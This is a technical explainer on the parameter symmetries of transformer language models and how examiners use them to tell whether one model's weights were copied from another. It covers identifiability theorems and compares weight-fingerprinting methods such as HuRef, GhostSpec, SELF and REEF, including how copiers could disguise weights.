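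The published lists of these changes don't all agree. The theorem in FPTQuant also allows reflections within a plane, but a reflection reverses the direction of rotation, so the score at distance t would use the angle for −t. *AWM*, a fingerprinting method by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists too few changes for queries and keys, including only rotations. Its similarity score is unaffected by rotations and uniform scaling, but if a copier scaled the 64 planes unequally, W_Q would change in a way that the score doesn't correct for. Yao and colleagues point out that unequal scales change the lengths of keys, the angles between keys, and the keys' principal directions, so none of these is a safe basis for comparison.

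The count of 128 assumes that every plane rotates at a different speed. Some models rotate only part of each head. If 32 of 128 coordinates rotate and 96 don't, the copier has 32 free parameters from the 16 rotating planes and 96² = 9,216 from the other coordinates. Other models leave RoPE out of certain layers, and in those layers any invertible A works again. The examiner therefore needs to check the RoPE settings layer by layer.

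The planes can't be swapped, because each rotates at its own speed. However, some software packages pair neighbouring coordinates, while others pair coordinate i with coordinate i + d_k/2. Converting a model from one format to the other reorders the columns of W_Q and W_K, so this reordering can be innocent, and an examiner should put both models in the same format before comparing them.

### Grouped-query attention and the order of heads

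An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads together, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. In standard attention, a copier can put the heads in any order by moving each head's four matrices together. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads per layer, which would allow 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orders if it used standard attention.

Grouped-query attention reduces this number. To save memory, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama 3 8B has eight groups of four query heads. A copier can reorder the groups and the query heads inside each group, but can't move a query head to another group, because it would then use the wrong keys and values. That leaves 8! · (4!)⁸ possible orders, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵. Zhang and Goldstein's formula allows even fewer because it uses the same internal order for every group, but the architecture doesn't require this.

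Sharing also limits the continuous changes. The key head of a group has only one A⁻ᵀ, so all query heads in the group must use the same A. Similarly, the value head has only one B, so the output matrix of every head in the group must begin with the same B⁻¹. Morrow calculates the effect for Llama-2 70B, which has 64 query heads of width 128 in eight groups. Without grouping or RoPE, the queries and keys of one layer would have 1,048,576 free parameters. Grouping cuts this to 131,072, and RoPE cuts it further to 1,024.

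### Query-key normalisation

Some recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, apply RMSNorm to each query and key just before RoPE, which rules out unequal plane scales. If a copier doubled one plane of a query and left the others alone, the query's length would change by an amount that depends on the token, and no fixed change to the keys could compensate. FPTQuant's condition for normalised queries and keys mentions only the gains, but its scales would also have to be equal.

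The learned gains also restrict rotation. They are applied between the normalisation and RoPE, with no weight matrix after them to fold them into, and they usually differ between the two coordinates of a plane. If the gains are left unchanged, a plane can only turn by 0 or 180 degrees, and turning it by 180 degrees flips the signs of both coordinates. Zhang and Goldstein therefore allow only sign changes here, with matching signs within each plane.

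A copier who also edits the gains can turn a plane by 90 degrees, if they swap its two gains, or move a factor from a plane's query gains to its key gains. The heads in a layer usually share one set of gains, so these changes have to be the same in every head. Normalisation also allows a new rescaling. It cancels the overall size of a query or key, so multiplying a head's whole W_Q or W_K by 3 has almost no effect and needs no correction elsewhere.

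### Biases

Biases remove none of these symmetries, because each bias changes along with its matrix. A query bias b_Q becomes b_Q A, a key bias b_K becomes b_K A⁻ᵀ, and a value bias b_V becomes b_V B. Morrow shows that two of these biases also give the copier extra numbers to change freely.

Without RoPE, a key bias b_K adds the same amount, the dot product of the query and b_K, to every score for a given query. Adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so a copier can set the key bias to any value without affecting the model. With RoPE, changing the key bias can affect the output, because the amount it adds to each score depends on the distance between the tokens.

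A value bias always contributes b_VW_O, since the attention shares add up to one. If the layer also has an output bias, the copier can move any part of this constant between the two biases. For a model like GPT-2, which has both biases and no RoPE, an examiner should ignore the key biases and merge the value biases into the output bias before comparing anything.

### Counting the free parameters

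In one layer of Llama 3 8B, the transformations of the queries and keys have 8 · 128 = 1,024 free parameters, those of the values and outputs have 8 · 16,384 = 131,072, and those of the MLP have 14,336. The total over 32 layers is about 4.7 million. The residual rotation adds 8.4 million, which brings the total to about 13 million, or 0.16% of the model's eight billion weights. A copier can use these transformations to change nearly every number in the file, but the 13 million parameters and the discrete reorderings fully describe those changes.

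The table lists changes to the weights inside a layer that leave its output the same. GL(n) is the group of all invertible n × n matrices. Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, a single attention layer without normalisation or biases has no symmetries beyond those listed. Their proof does not settle whether the same is true of a whole transformer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a copier can also reorder the experts.

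| Component | Group of allowed changes | Free parameters | Limiting feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with ReLU | permutation, and a positive factor per neuron | m | ReLU blocks negative factors and mixing |
| MLP with GELU | permutation | 0 | the activation is curved |
| Gated MLP with SiLU | one permutation for G, U and D, and a non-zero factor per up column | m | the activation on the gate branch |
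| Values and outputs | GL(d_v) per value head | d_v² per value head | query heads in a group share one B |
| Queries and keys, no RoPE | GL(d_k) per key head | d_k² per key head | query heads in a group share one A |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | a common angle and reciprocal scales per plane | d_k per key head | each plane rotates at its own speed |
| Queries and keys, RoPE and normalisation with unequal gains | turns of 180° per plane, an overall scale per head, and factors moved between gains | 1 per query head, 1 per key head and d_k/2 per layer | fixed vector length and shared gains |
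| Order of heads | permutations of groups, and of query heads within each group | 0 | shared keys and values |
| Key bias, no RoPE | any shift | d_k per key head | RoPE gives the bias an effect |
| Value bias | any shift that the output bias undoes | d_v per value head | the layer needs an output bias |

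## Checking whether the list of symmetries is complete

A copier might use a change that isn't in the table. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their list leaves out changes that preserve the output only for particular weights. If no listed symmetry produces a match, the suspect could still be a copy, unless two networks that compute the same function are always related by a listed symmetry. Mathematicians call a network identifiable when a listed symmetry relates it to every other network that computes the same function.

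### Tanh networks

The first results were about tanh, a smooth activation that rises from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that sign flips and reorderings are the only symmetries of a tanh network with one hidden layer, under mild conditions. Write the network as

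Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(xaⱼ + bⱼ) + c,

where the column aⱼ holds neuron j's incoming weights. The theorem assumes that no vⱼ or aⱼ is zero, and that no two neurons have the same aⱼ and bⱼ up to a common sign. A network with m neurons then has exactly 2ᵐ · m! equivalent versions, or eight for two neurons.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, explain the result through linear dependence: if two networks agree everywhere, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh terms that is constant. The poles of tanh, the complex inputs at which it becomes infinite, show why such a sum must cancel term by term:

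1. Follow both networks along a line x = tu, with u chosen so that neurons with different weights stay different. Each term becomes v tanh(ωt + θ), and a sign flip makes ω positive.
2. Combine any terms with the same ω and θ. By assumption, each combination contains at most one neuron from each network.
3. Let t be a complex number. The term's poles lie at t = −θ/ω + iπ(k + ½)/ω for every integer k, so a larger ω puts the first pole closer to the real axis.
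4. Take a term with the largest ω. Terms with a smaller ω have their first poles further from the axis, and terms with the same ω but a different θ have theirs to the left or right. Nothing can cancel this term's first pole, so its coefficient must be zero.
5. Remove the term and repeat. Every coefficient turns out to be zero, so each neuron in one network has a partner in the other with the same weights, up to a sign flip.

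*For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) proved a similar result for feedback networks, in which neurons act on one another continuously over time. Albertini, Sontag and Maillot also extended the one-layer theorem to other activations whose shifted and stretched copies are linearly independent.

Charles Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) shows that, under certain conditions, the function a deep tanh network computes determines the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to reorderings and sign flips. Fefferman and Markel list the conditions in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. No weight or bias may be zero, and the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value. The ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron must not be a fraction whose denominator is below a certain bound. Randomly chosen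 weights satisfy all these conditions. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) points out that Fefferman chose the conditions because the proof needed them. Vlačić and Bölcskei later settled the question for tanh networks in general.

Vlačić and Bölcskei give a very different example, the clipped ReLU ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which satisfies ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1). Anyone can use this identity to replace one neuron with two, and can repeat the step on the new neurons indefinitely.

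### Reducible networks

Sussmann's conditions exclude reducible networks, which contain more neurons than are necessary to compute their function. The surplus neurons give a copier more ways to change the weights without changing the function, as small changes to the earlier ReLU example show.

Suppose the neuron with incoming weights (1, 3) has an outgoing weight of 0 instead of 4. The neuron then has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any values. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron whose row of D is zero has 8,192 such weights, 4,096 in its gate column and 4,096 in its up column. A copier can overwrite all of them, so a mismatch there is no evidence against copying.

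Suppose two neurons have the same incoming weights, (1, 3), and outgoing weights 1 and 3. Only the sum of the outgoing weights affects the output, so −10 and 14 would give the same result. If the outgoing weights are instead 5 and −5, the neurons cancel, and a copier can change their shared incoming weights to any values.

Random training is unlikely to produce exactly duplicated neurons or zero weights, but editing a model can. Pruning sets weights to zero, and some methods widen a model by copying neurons. An examiner should therefore remove dead neurons and merge duplicates in both models before looking for a match.

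### ReLU networks

An observer can see where a ReLU network's function bends, although ReLU has no poles and outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary, where xaⱼ + bⱼ = 0. The boundaries of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry in 2020 to reconstruct ReLU networks from their outputs. A boundary's position gives the neuron's incoming weights up to scale, and its bends show which layer the neuron belongs to.

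The bend alone doesn't show which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, flipping a neuron to the other side changes the function only by a linear term, and the terms from several flipped neurons can cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair of networks:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

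ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), for example, the first gives 2 − 6 = −4 and the second gives 4 + 2 − 10 = −4. But no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. The example contradicts a lemma in an earlier paper on ReLU symmetries. Ramakrishnan proves that networks without such extra symmetries are dense among those with one hidden layer, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights can remove the extra symmetries.

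GELU and SiLU satisfy the same identity, so the example also works with GELU. But it is unlikely to matter in a trained transformer, because the linear terms of the flipped neurons would have to cancel in every entry of a matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has width 768, that matrix has 768² = 589,824 entries.

Depth can hide weights in a less fragile way. Consider a second-layer neuron that computes

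ReLU(w · ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1).

For positive x, the second term is zero and the neuron stays off for every w ≤ 0. For negative x, w multiplies zero. So w could be −1 or −50 without changing the function, even if other second-layer neurons depend on both first-layer neurons. w can still vary this way after small changes to the other weights.

Theorems about deep ReLU networks often prove only that some weight settings are identifiable. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that if layer widths never increase and are all at least two, there is an open set of weights that can be identified among generic ones. An open set contains every sufficiently small change to each of its members, but it can be a small part of the weight space. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) that weights with no hidden symmetries exist whenever no layer is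 narrower than the input. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that hidden symmetries become more likely as depth increases and less likely as width increases.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the existence result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. They also found open sets of weights where no neuron can be removed, but the weights can still change continuously, in ways the listed symmetries don't cover, without changing the network's output. So removing surplus neurons doesn't guarantee that the list of symmetries is complete.

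### Attention layers and whole transformers

Tran and colleagues' theorem on single attention layers with RoPE extends an earlier result for plain attention from *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024). The earlier result assumes that every head's four matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same product W_QW_Kᵀ. Two heads with the same product would always attend to the same positions, so only the sum of their W_VW_O products would affect the output, as with duplicate neurons. The proof resembles Sussmann's. Multiplying out the softmax denominators leaves a sum of exponentials, and terms with different exponents cannot cancel for every input.

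Other papers cover variants of this layer. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) covers grouped-query attention with the heads in a fixed order. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, cover the attention used in GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen. Their companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, describes this result as a classification of symmetries within attention heads, a narrower claim than the first paper's title suggests.

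Mixture-of-experts routers have a symmetry besides the reordering of experts. Adding the same vector to every expert's column in the router shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) classifies the symmetries of routers that use all experts or only the highest-scoring ones, but treats each expert as a black box.

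Knowing every symmetry of each layer isn't enough to list every symmetry of the network, because a later layer might undo a change made in an earlier one. Tran and colleagues knew of no complete classification across the layers of deep models. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed deep non-linear attention as an open problem. Konda has since solved it for stacks of softmax attention layers with one head each and no causal mask, skip connections or MLPs (*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, 2026).

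Konda's proof separates the layers by the size of their effects. If all tokens are identical, attention only averages equal vectors, and the combined value matrices can be recovered from the output. If the tokens instead differ by a small amount ε, the first layer shifts their mean by an amount proportional to ε² and shrinks their differences to about ε³. The second layer therefore shifts the mean by about ε⁶, and the third by about ε¹⁸. After subtracting the effects of the known layers, one can solve for the next. For almost all weights, this determines each layer's attention scores as a function of the original input.

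None of these results covers a whole decoder transformer, with its residual stream, normalisation, several heads and MLPs. The earlier table therefore lists known symmetries, and it has been proved complete only for some of these parts.

### Recovering weights from outputs

An identifiability theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find the weights. In Konda's construction, setting ε = 0.1 makes the third layer's effect about 10⁻¹⁸, while ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. When Konda tested recovery of the only unknown parameter in a small network, increasing the output noise from about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ raised the typical error from 0.5% to 131%.

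Researchers have recovered small networks by choosing inputs carefully and measuring the outputs precisely. Konda cites algorithms that do this for single attention layers, including those with several heads. These algorithms feed in arbitrary real-valued vectors, whereas a public chatbot accepts only text.

The output matrix of a language model is much easier to recover. Every list of token scores equals nW_head for some normalised vector n of width d, so all the lists lie in a space of at most d dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Collecting more than d lists reveals d and determines W_head up to an invertible d × d matrix. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the output matrices of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers.

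These limits help an examiner interpret a match. If hundreds of matrices deep inside a suspect model match the base model's, the developer almost certainly had the weights and didn't reconstruct them from outputs. A match in the last layer is weaker evidence. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant. An independent student that imitated its teacher perfectly would therefore show this relation too.

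### Models that behave almost the same

Completeness theorems assume that two networks compute exactly the same function on all inputs. Further training breaks that equality, and so does rounding after a rotation. Equal performance is an even weaker condition. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that symmetries generally don't connect all the weight settings with the same loss.

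The inputs are also limited. The attention theorems assume that each token can be any real vector, but a language model receives only the vectors in its embedding matrix. Even its answers to all texts up to some length would cover only finitely many inputs. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that restricting the inputs can only increase the number of networks that fit.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies this extra freedom when a layer's inputs occupy only part of the available space. Suppose the second input is always twice the first. A neuron with incoming weights (1, 3) then computes x₁ + 6x₁ = 7x₁, and so does one with weights (7, 0). The two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.32, yet the neurons give the same output on every input they receive. They would differ only on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0), where they would give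 1 and 7. In general, if the inputs span k of d dimensions, each neuron has d − k free parameters.

Real hidden states usually vary a little in every direction, so a copier who changes the weights along rarely used directions also changes the outputs slightly. An examiner who cannot align two sets of weights with the listed symmetries therefore hasn't proved that the models are independent. It helps to run ordinary text through both models and compare the products xW as well as the matrices W, because directions that the inputs rarely use then have little effect on the comparison.

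Those rarely used directions can also provide evidence of descent. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of terms xᵀδ, where x is an input to the layer and δ is the error signal at its output. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the weights along a direction that no input uses. In the example, the unused direction is (2, −1), and its dot product with the weights (1, 3) is −1. Fine-tuning on similar inputs would leave this value at −1, whereas replacing the weights with (7, 0) changes it to 14. With Adam or weight decay, this is only approximately true. But unlike similar behaviour, a shared starting point can explain why two models match along directions that barely affect their behaviour.

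## Computing weight features that the symmetries leave unchanged

The list of symmetries shows an examiner which invariants to compute.

### Products in which the changes cancel

A copier can replace W_V with W_VB and W_O with B⁻¹W_O for any invertible B. Take W_V = diag(2, 1), W_O = I and a matrix B with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new value matrix has rows (2, 2) and (0, 1), and its singular values are about 2.92 and 0.68 instead of 2 and 1. The new output matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and its singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62 instead of 1 and 1. The product of the two new matrices is still diag(2, 1), because B and B⁻¹ cancel. Comparing products would therefore find a copy that comparing the singular values of single matrices would miss.

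The query-key product W_QW_Kᵀ is unchanged for the same reason. With RoPE, a copier can't mix the planes, so each plane's product is also unchanged. A head of width 128 therefore gives an examiner 64 products to compare instead of one.

Adding the products of all heads in a layer removes the effect of head order. In models with query-key normalisation, however, a copier can triple one head's W_Q without affecting the output, and that head then counts for more in the sum. For these models, the examiner should multiply in the query and key gains, compute each head's product separately and scale it to a standard size.

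In a gated MLP, the product UD is the sum over neurons of each neuron's up column times its down row. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms, and rescaling cancels within each term, so neither changes UD. Rescaling can change GD, because doubling a neuron's up column and halving its down row leaves the layer's output unchanged but halves that neuron's term in GD. For the gate branch, GGᵀ works instead, since rescaling a gate column in a SiLU layer changes the output in a way that rescaling the other weights can't undo.

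All of these products are d × d matrices. If the examiner folds the gains first, a rotation R of the residual stream turns each product M into RᵀMR. This changes the entries of M but not its singular values, its eigenvalues (the factors by which M stretches vectors whose direction it preserves) or its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). The examiner can either keep only these numbers or multiply M on both sides by matrices that rotate with it, so that the rotations cancel.

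### HuRef and the embedding matrix

Boyi Zeng and colleagues chose the second option in HuRef, a fingerprint from 2024. It puts the embedding matrix on both sides:

EW_QW_KᵀEᵀ, EW_VW_OEᵀ and EGDEᵀ.

Each entry belongs to a pair of tokens. In the first product, it is roughly the attention score that one token's embedding would give another's at distance zero. Rotation cancels, because (ER)(RᵀMR)(RᵀEᵀ) = EMEᵀ. The full matrix would have one row and one column per vocabulary item, so in practice the examiner selects some tokens and computes the cosine similarity between the two models' smaller matrices. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, used 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers. The similarity score stayed at 1.0000 when they reordered the neurons, attention coordinates and residual channels of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

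Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) showed in *SELF* that someone can search for tokens that raise the score between unrelated models. To prevent a dishonest accuser from doing this, the examiner should fix the token list before looking at the suspect model.

A more serious weakness comes from the gains. For two ordinary fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B, Zhu and colleagues measured scores between 0.988 and 1.0 on the three products. They then rotated the residual stream of both fine-tunes and of Llama-2, and replaced their gains. The scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.16, while three independent models scored between −0.01 and 0.13. On the second and third products, the rotated copies still scored slightly higher (at least 0.07) than the independent models (at most 0.04), but six models are too few to base a test on.

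Let Γ hold the base model's gains and Γ′ the copier's. The copier's stored query matrix is now Γ′⁻¹RᵀΓW_Q, so HuRef's first product begins with ERΓ′⁻¹RᵀΓW_Q, where R and Rᵀ can't cancel because Γ′⁻¹ is between them. Folding the copier's gains into the stored matrix multiplies it by Γ′, which leaves ERRᵀΓW_Q = EΓW_Q. Folding the base model's gains into its query matrix gives the same expression.

We can check this with the two-channel example from the discussion of folding. The base model has the token embedding (1, 7), gains (3, 1) and the stored column (1, 2), so HuRef would compute 1 + 14 = 15. The rotated copy has the embedding (−5, 5). If the copier sets the gains to (2, 1), the stored column is (0.1, 3.6) and HuRef would compute −0.5 + 18 = 17.5. After folding, the columns are (3, 2) and (0.2, 3.6), and the result is 17 for both models.

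Zhu and colleagues did not test this repair, but it is exact up to rounding for the first two products. The third also needs U in place of G, because otherwise a copier can still change it by rescaling neurons unequally.

Folding can't undo the effect of long training. Tang and colleagues got a HuRef score of 0.46 for a Chinese version of Llama-2 7B trained on another 13 billion tokens, but only 0.02 for CodeLlama, which was trained on another 500 billion. Zhang and colleagues quote a score of 0.26 for CodeLlama from earlier work. The two CodeLlama scores may differ because they were computed with different tokens or layers, which is another reason to fix those choices in advance.

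### GhostSpec and SELF

The other option is to compare only numbers that a rotation can't change. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostSpec, which computes the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O in every layer. To compare two layers, it keeps the largest singular values, rescales each list to run from 0 to 1, and takes the mean squared difference between the lists. How many values it keeps depends on the effective rank, an estimate of the number of directions that matter in a matrix.

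To compare models of different depths, GhostSpec pairs every layer of the shallower model with a layer of the deeper one, keeping the order and adding a penalty for each layer skipped between two matches. It finds the pairing with the lowest total of differences and penalties one layer at a time, by extending the best pairings of the first i − 1 layers to find the best pairing of the first i layers that ends at layer j of the deeper model. It then converts the average difference along this path into a similarity between 0 and 1. A second version reduces each layer to the mean of its rescaled singular values and correlates the resulting curves across depth.

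Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 55 pairs built around Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The first version reached an F1 score of 0.987 and the second 0.973. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are in fact related with the share of related pairs that the method flags. They chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the same 55 pairs, so results on new pairs could be worse. Reordering the MLP neurons or applying random rotations and scalings inside attention left the first version's score for Llama-2 7B at 0.976, the same as for the ordinary fine-tune Vicuna.

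SELF uses only the query and key weights. In each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, which gives a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. To compare two models, it scales each list to unit length and adds up the absolute differences. For any two matrices X and Y of suitable shape, XY and YX have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so SELF's eigenvalues are also those of W_QW_Kᵀ, and both lists describe the same matrix.

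If further training adds a change ΔM to M, no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of ΔM, but eigenvalues can move further. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues. Replacing its lower-left entry with 0.0001 moves them to 0.01 and −0.01, a shift a hundred times the size of the change.

Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between models' fingerprints. Descendants of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-2 7B were less than 21 from their base models, while unrelated models were more than 34 away, and the threshold was set at 24. Three of DeepSeek's R1 distillations were within 5 of their documented bases. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, reordering the residual channels moved the fingerprint by 0.0049, and random invertible changes to the queries and keys of eight layers moved it by 0.0259. Zhang and colleagues also tried to train Llama-2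 7B until its fingerprint resembled Qwen's. The model's perplexity on one test rose as high as 4,071, but its fingerprint stayed about 6 from the original and 53 from Qwen's.

GhostSpec and SELF leave the normalisation gains out of their products, and neither reports a test with a general rotation of the residual stream. Even without a rotation, folding the gains into the weights changes the query-key product to ΓW_QW_KᵀΓ, which usually has a different spectrum. Folding the gains in both models before computing the products fixes this too.

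### Why unrelated models can have similar spectra

GhostSpec gave the unrelated models Llama-2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B a similarity of 0.78. Random matrices show how this can happen. Two large matrices of the same shape, filled with independent Gaussian numbers of the same variance, have a cosine similarity near zero, yet their singular values follow almost the same curve. Training moves some of the larger singular values off that curve, but similar training recipes may move them in similar ways.

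Small models that share a training recipe are especially hard to separate. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters. The distance between singular values ranked a related pair as more similar than an unrelated pair only 73% of the time, while plain cosine similarity did so every time on the undisguised models.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, treat the resemblance as useful information. They found that the leading singular values of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B fall off along nearly the same curve, while those of Llama 3.1 8B differ. They measure each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They call the list of these measurements a spectral trace fingerprint, and compare two models by correlating their measurements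 across layers. In tests on more than 110 pairs, scores were generally lowest for models of separate origin, higher for different-sized models in one series and close to 1 for models with a common base. Pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models averaged 0.479, which falls between the scores for separate origins and those for different sizes in one series.

That ordering should make an examiner cautious, because a raised score can come from a shared recipe. Two models of different sizes in one series count as independent if each started from its own random weights. The measure is also easy to change without affecting what the model computes. Doubling all the up columns in one layer and halving the down rows changes the sizes of both matrices, and similar changes affect the four attention matrices. Once the gains are folded in, only the gate matrix's size is safe. The robustness tests that Chen and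 colleagues list cover quantisation, pruning, merging and distillation, but none of these preserves the model's function.

They add a finer measure for models with a common base, based on the angles between the leading singular directions of corresponding matrices. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 when they increased the share of one dataset used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B from 10% to 100%, while the other scores stayed near 1. But these directions depend on coordinates, so an examiner should undo any reordering or rotation before using this measure.

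A spectrum also omits how the matrices in different layers relate to one another. Suppose the product in some layer is diag(2, 1) in one model and diag(1, 2) in another, and both models have diag(3, 1) in the next layer. The products diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) have the same singular values and eigenvalues. But multiplying matching entries of the two layers and adding the results gives 6 + 1 = 7 in the first model and 3 + 2 = 5 in the second. Every layer has to rotate with the same R, so no rotation can change this sum, and the two models differ even though all their spectra agree.

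An examiner can compute such sums for every pair of layers. A model with 32 layers, each with a query-key, a value-output and an up-down product, has 96 matrices and 4,560 pairs of matrices. Dividing each sum by the sizes of the two matrices also removes any uniform scaling.

### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury preserve much more information by comparing the entries of the products instead of their spectra. They start from the fact that training a network with a residual stream gives the product of a block's input and output matrices an unusually large trace. The product therefore contains a multiple of the identity matrix, usually negative. Independent models share this feature, so it makes them look slightly related.

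The method corrects for this by subtracting the identity part, (tr(M)/d)I, from each product M. For diag(2, 1), this leaves diag(0.5, −0.5). The method then computes cosine similarities between the remainders, pairs the two models' blocks to maximize the total similarity, and averages over the pairs. On the small GPT-2 models, subtracting the identity part reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

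Vicuna scored 0.996 against Llama-2 7B, and CodeLlama scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models scored at most 0.0004, far below even CodeLlama's score. Thakur and Khoury also shuffled the MLP neurons of fine-tuned models from four families of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score changed by less than 10⁻⁷, while direct cosine similarity dropped by more than 0.93 in every case. They tested rescaling only on small ReLU-type networks, because it would have changed what GPT-2's GELU layers compute.

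Rotating the residual stream defeats the method. For example, turning diag(0.5, −0.5) by 45 degrees gives a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and two equal entries of size 0.5 off it, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0. A copier can rotate an ordinary Llama or Mistral model without changing its outputs by first folding the learned gains into the adjacent weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that the outputs stay the same even if the copier writes in new gains. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge the weakness but wrongly argue that learned gains prevent the rotation. An examiner therefore can't rule out copying from a score near zero without also testing for rotation.

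### Inner products between hidden states

An examiner can run the same text through both models and compare their residual stream vectors instead of their weights. Symmetry changes inside a layer don't affect these vectors, and neither does folding. A rotation R does change them, but it preserves their inner products, because (xR)(yR)ᵀ = xyᵀ. For example, the vectors (1, 7) and (2, 1) have the inner product 2 + 7 = 9. The rotation used earlier turns them into (−5, 5) and (0.4, 2.2), whose inner product is also −2 + 11 = 9.

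Centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds a similarity score from this fact. Put the hidden states for n inputs into the rows of X for one model and Y for the other. The n × n matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold all inner products within each model, so the models can have different widths. With H = I − J/n, where J is a matrix of ones, the score is

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)).

Multiplying by H subtracts the average state, and the denominator removes overall scale.

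REEF, a method from 2024, uses CKA to compare two models' hidden states at layer 18, taken at the last token of each of 200 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. It treats models that score below 0.5 as unrelated. Tang and colleagues found that 200 inputs are too few for the standard formula. Two independently generated sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 dimensions had a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so K and L are both close to a multiple of the identity and resemble each other. A corrected formula that removes the diagonals gives 0.001.

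Even with the correction, REEF doesn't cleanly separate related models from unrelated ones. Among 14 models, unrelated pairs averaged 0.646 and related pairs 0.801, but the two groups overlapped. For example, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Training seems to cause much of the resemblance between unrelated models. In another comparison, of seven unrelated models, the average corrected CKA fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones.

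*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of channels that become active together. It uses independent component analysis, a technique borrowed from brain imaging, to find 64 groups in each model from ten text samples, then averages each group's activity at every token. The fingerprint score is the highest rank correlation between any group in one model and any group in the other. The chat version of Llama-2 7B scored 0.949 with Llama-2 7B and 0.206 with the independent OpenLLaMA. Reordering and rescaling left scores of at least 0.98.

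This score is the largest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations, so it is partly due to chance. Qwen2.5 7B also scored 0.537 with the 3B model from the same series. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the models belong to one family, but it is a possible false alarm for an examiner asking about inherited weights. The groups are sets of individual channels, and rotation mixes channels, so the method could miss a rotated copy, a case Liu and colleagues did not test.

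Tang and colleagues propose a trajectory fingerprint that does not rely on individual channels. For each prompt and layer, it records the length of the layer's update relative to the incoming hidden state, the change in this ratio from the previous layer, and the distance of the new state from the initial embedding. Any rotation leaves these values unchanged because they are computed from lengths, although the published tests cover only reordering. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248, and a threshold of 0.5 classified all 770 pairs correctly.

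Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned models to evade the fingerprint. This pushed the similarity towards −1 on the prompts used in the attack, but the similarity stayed above 0.5 on a private set of prompts, so the examiner should keep the test prompts secret. Even with secret prompts, a developer could train an independent student to reproduce a teacher's hidden states, and the student could then score highly on any of these methods without inheriting any of the teacher's weights.

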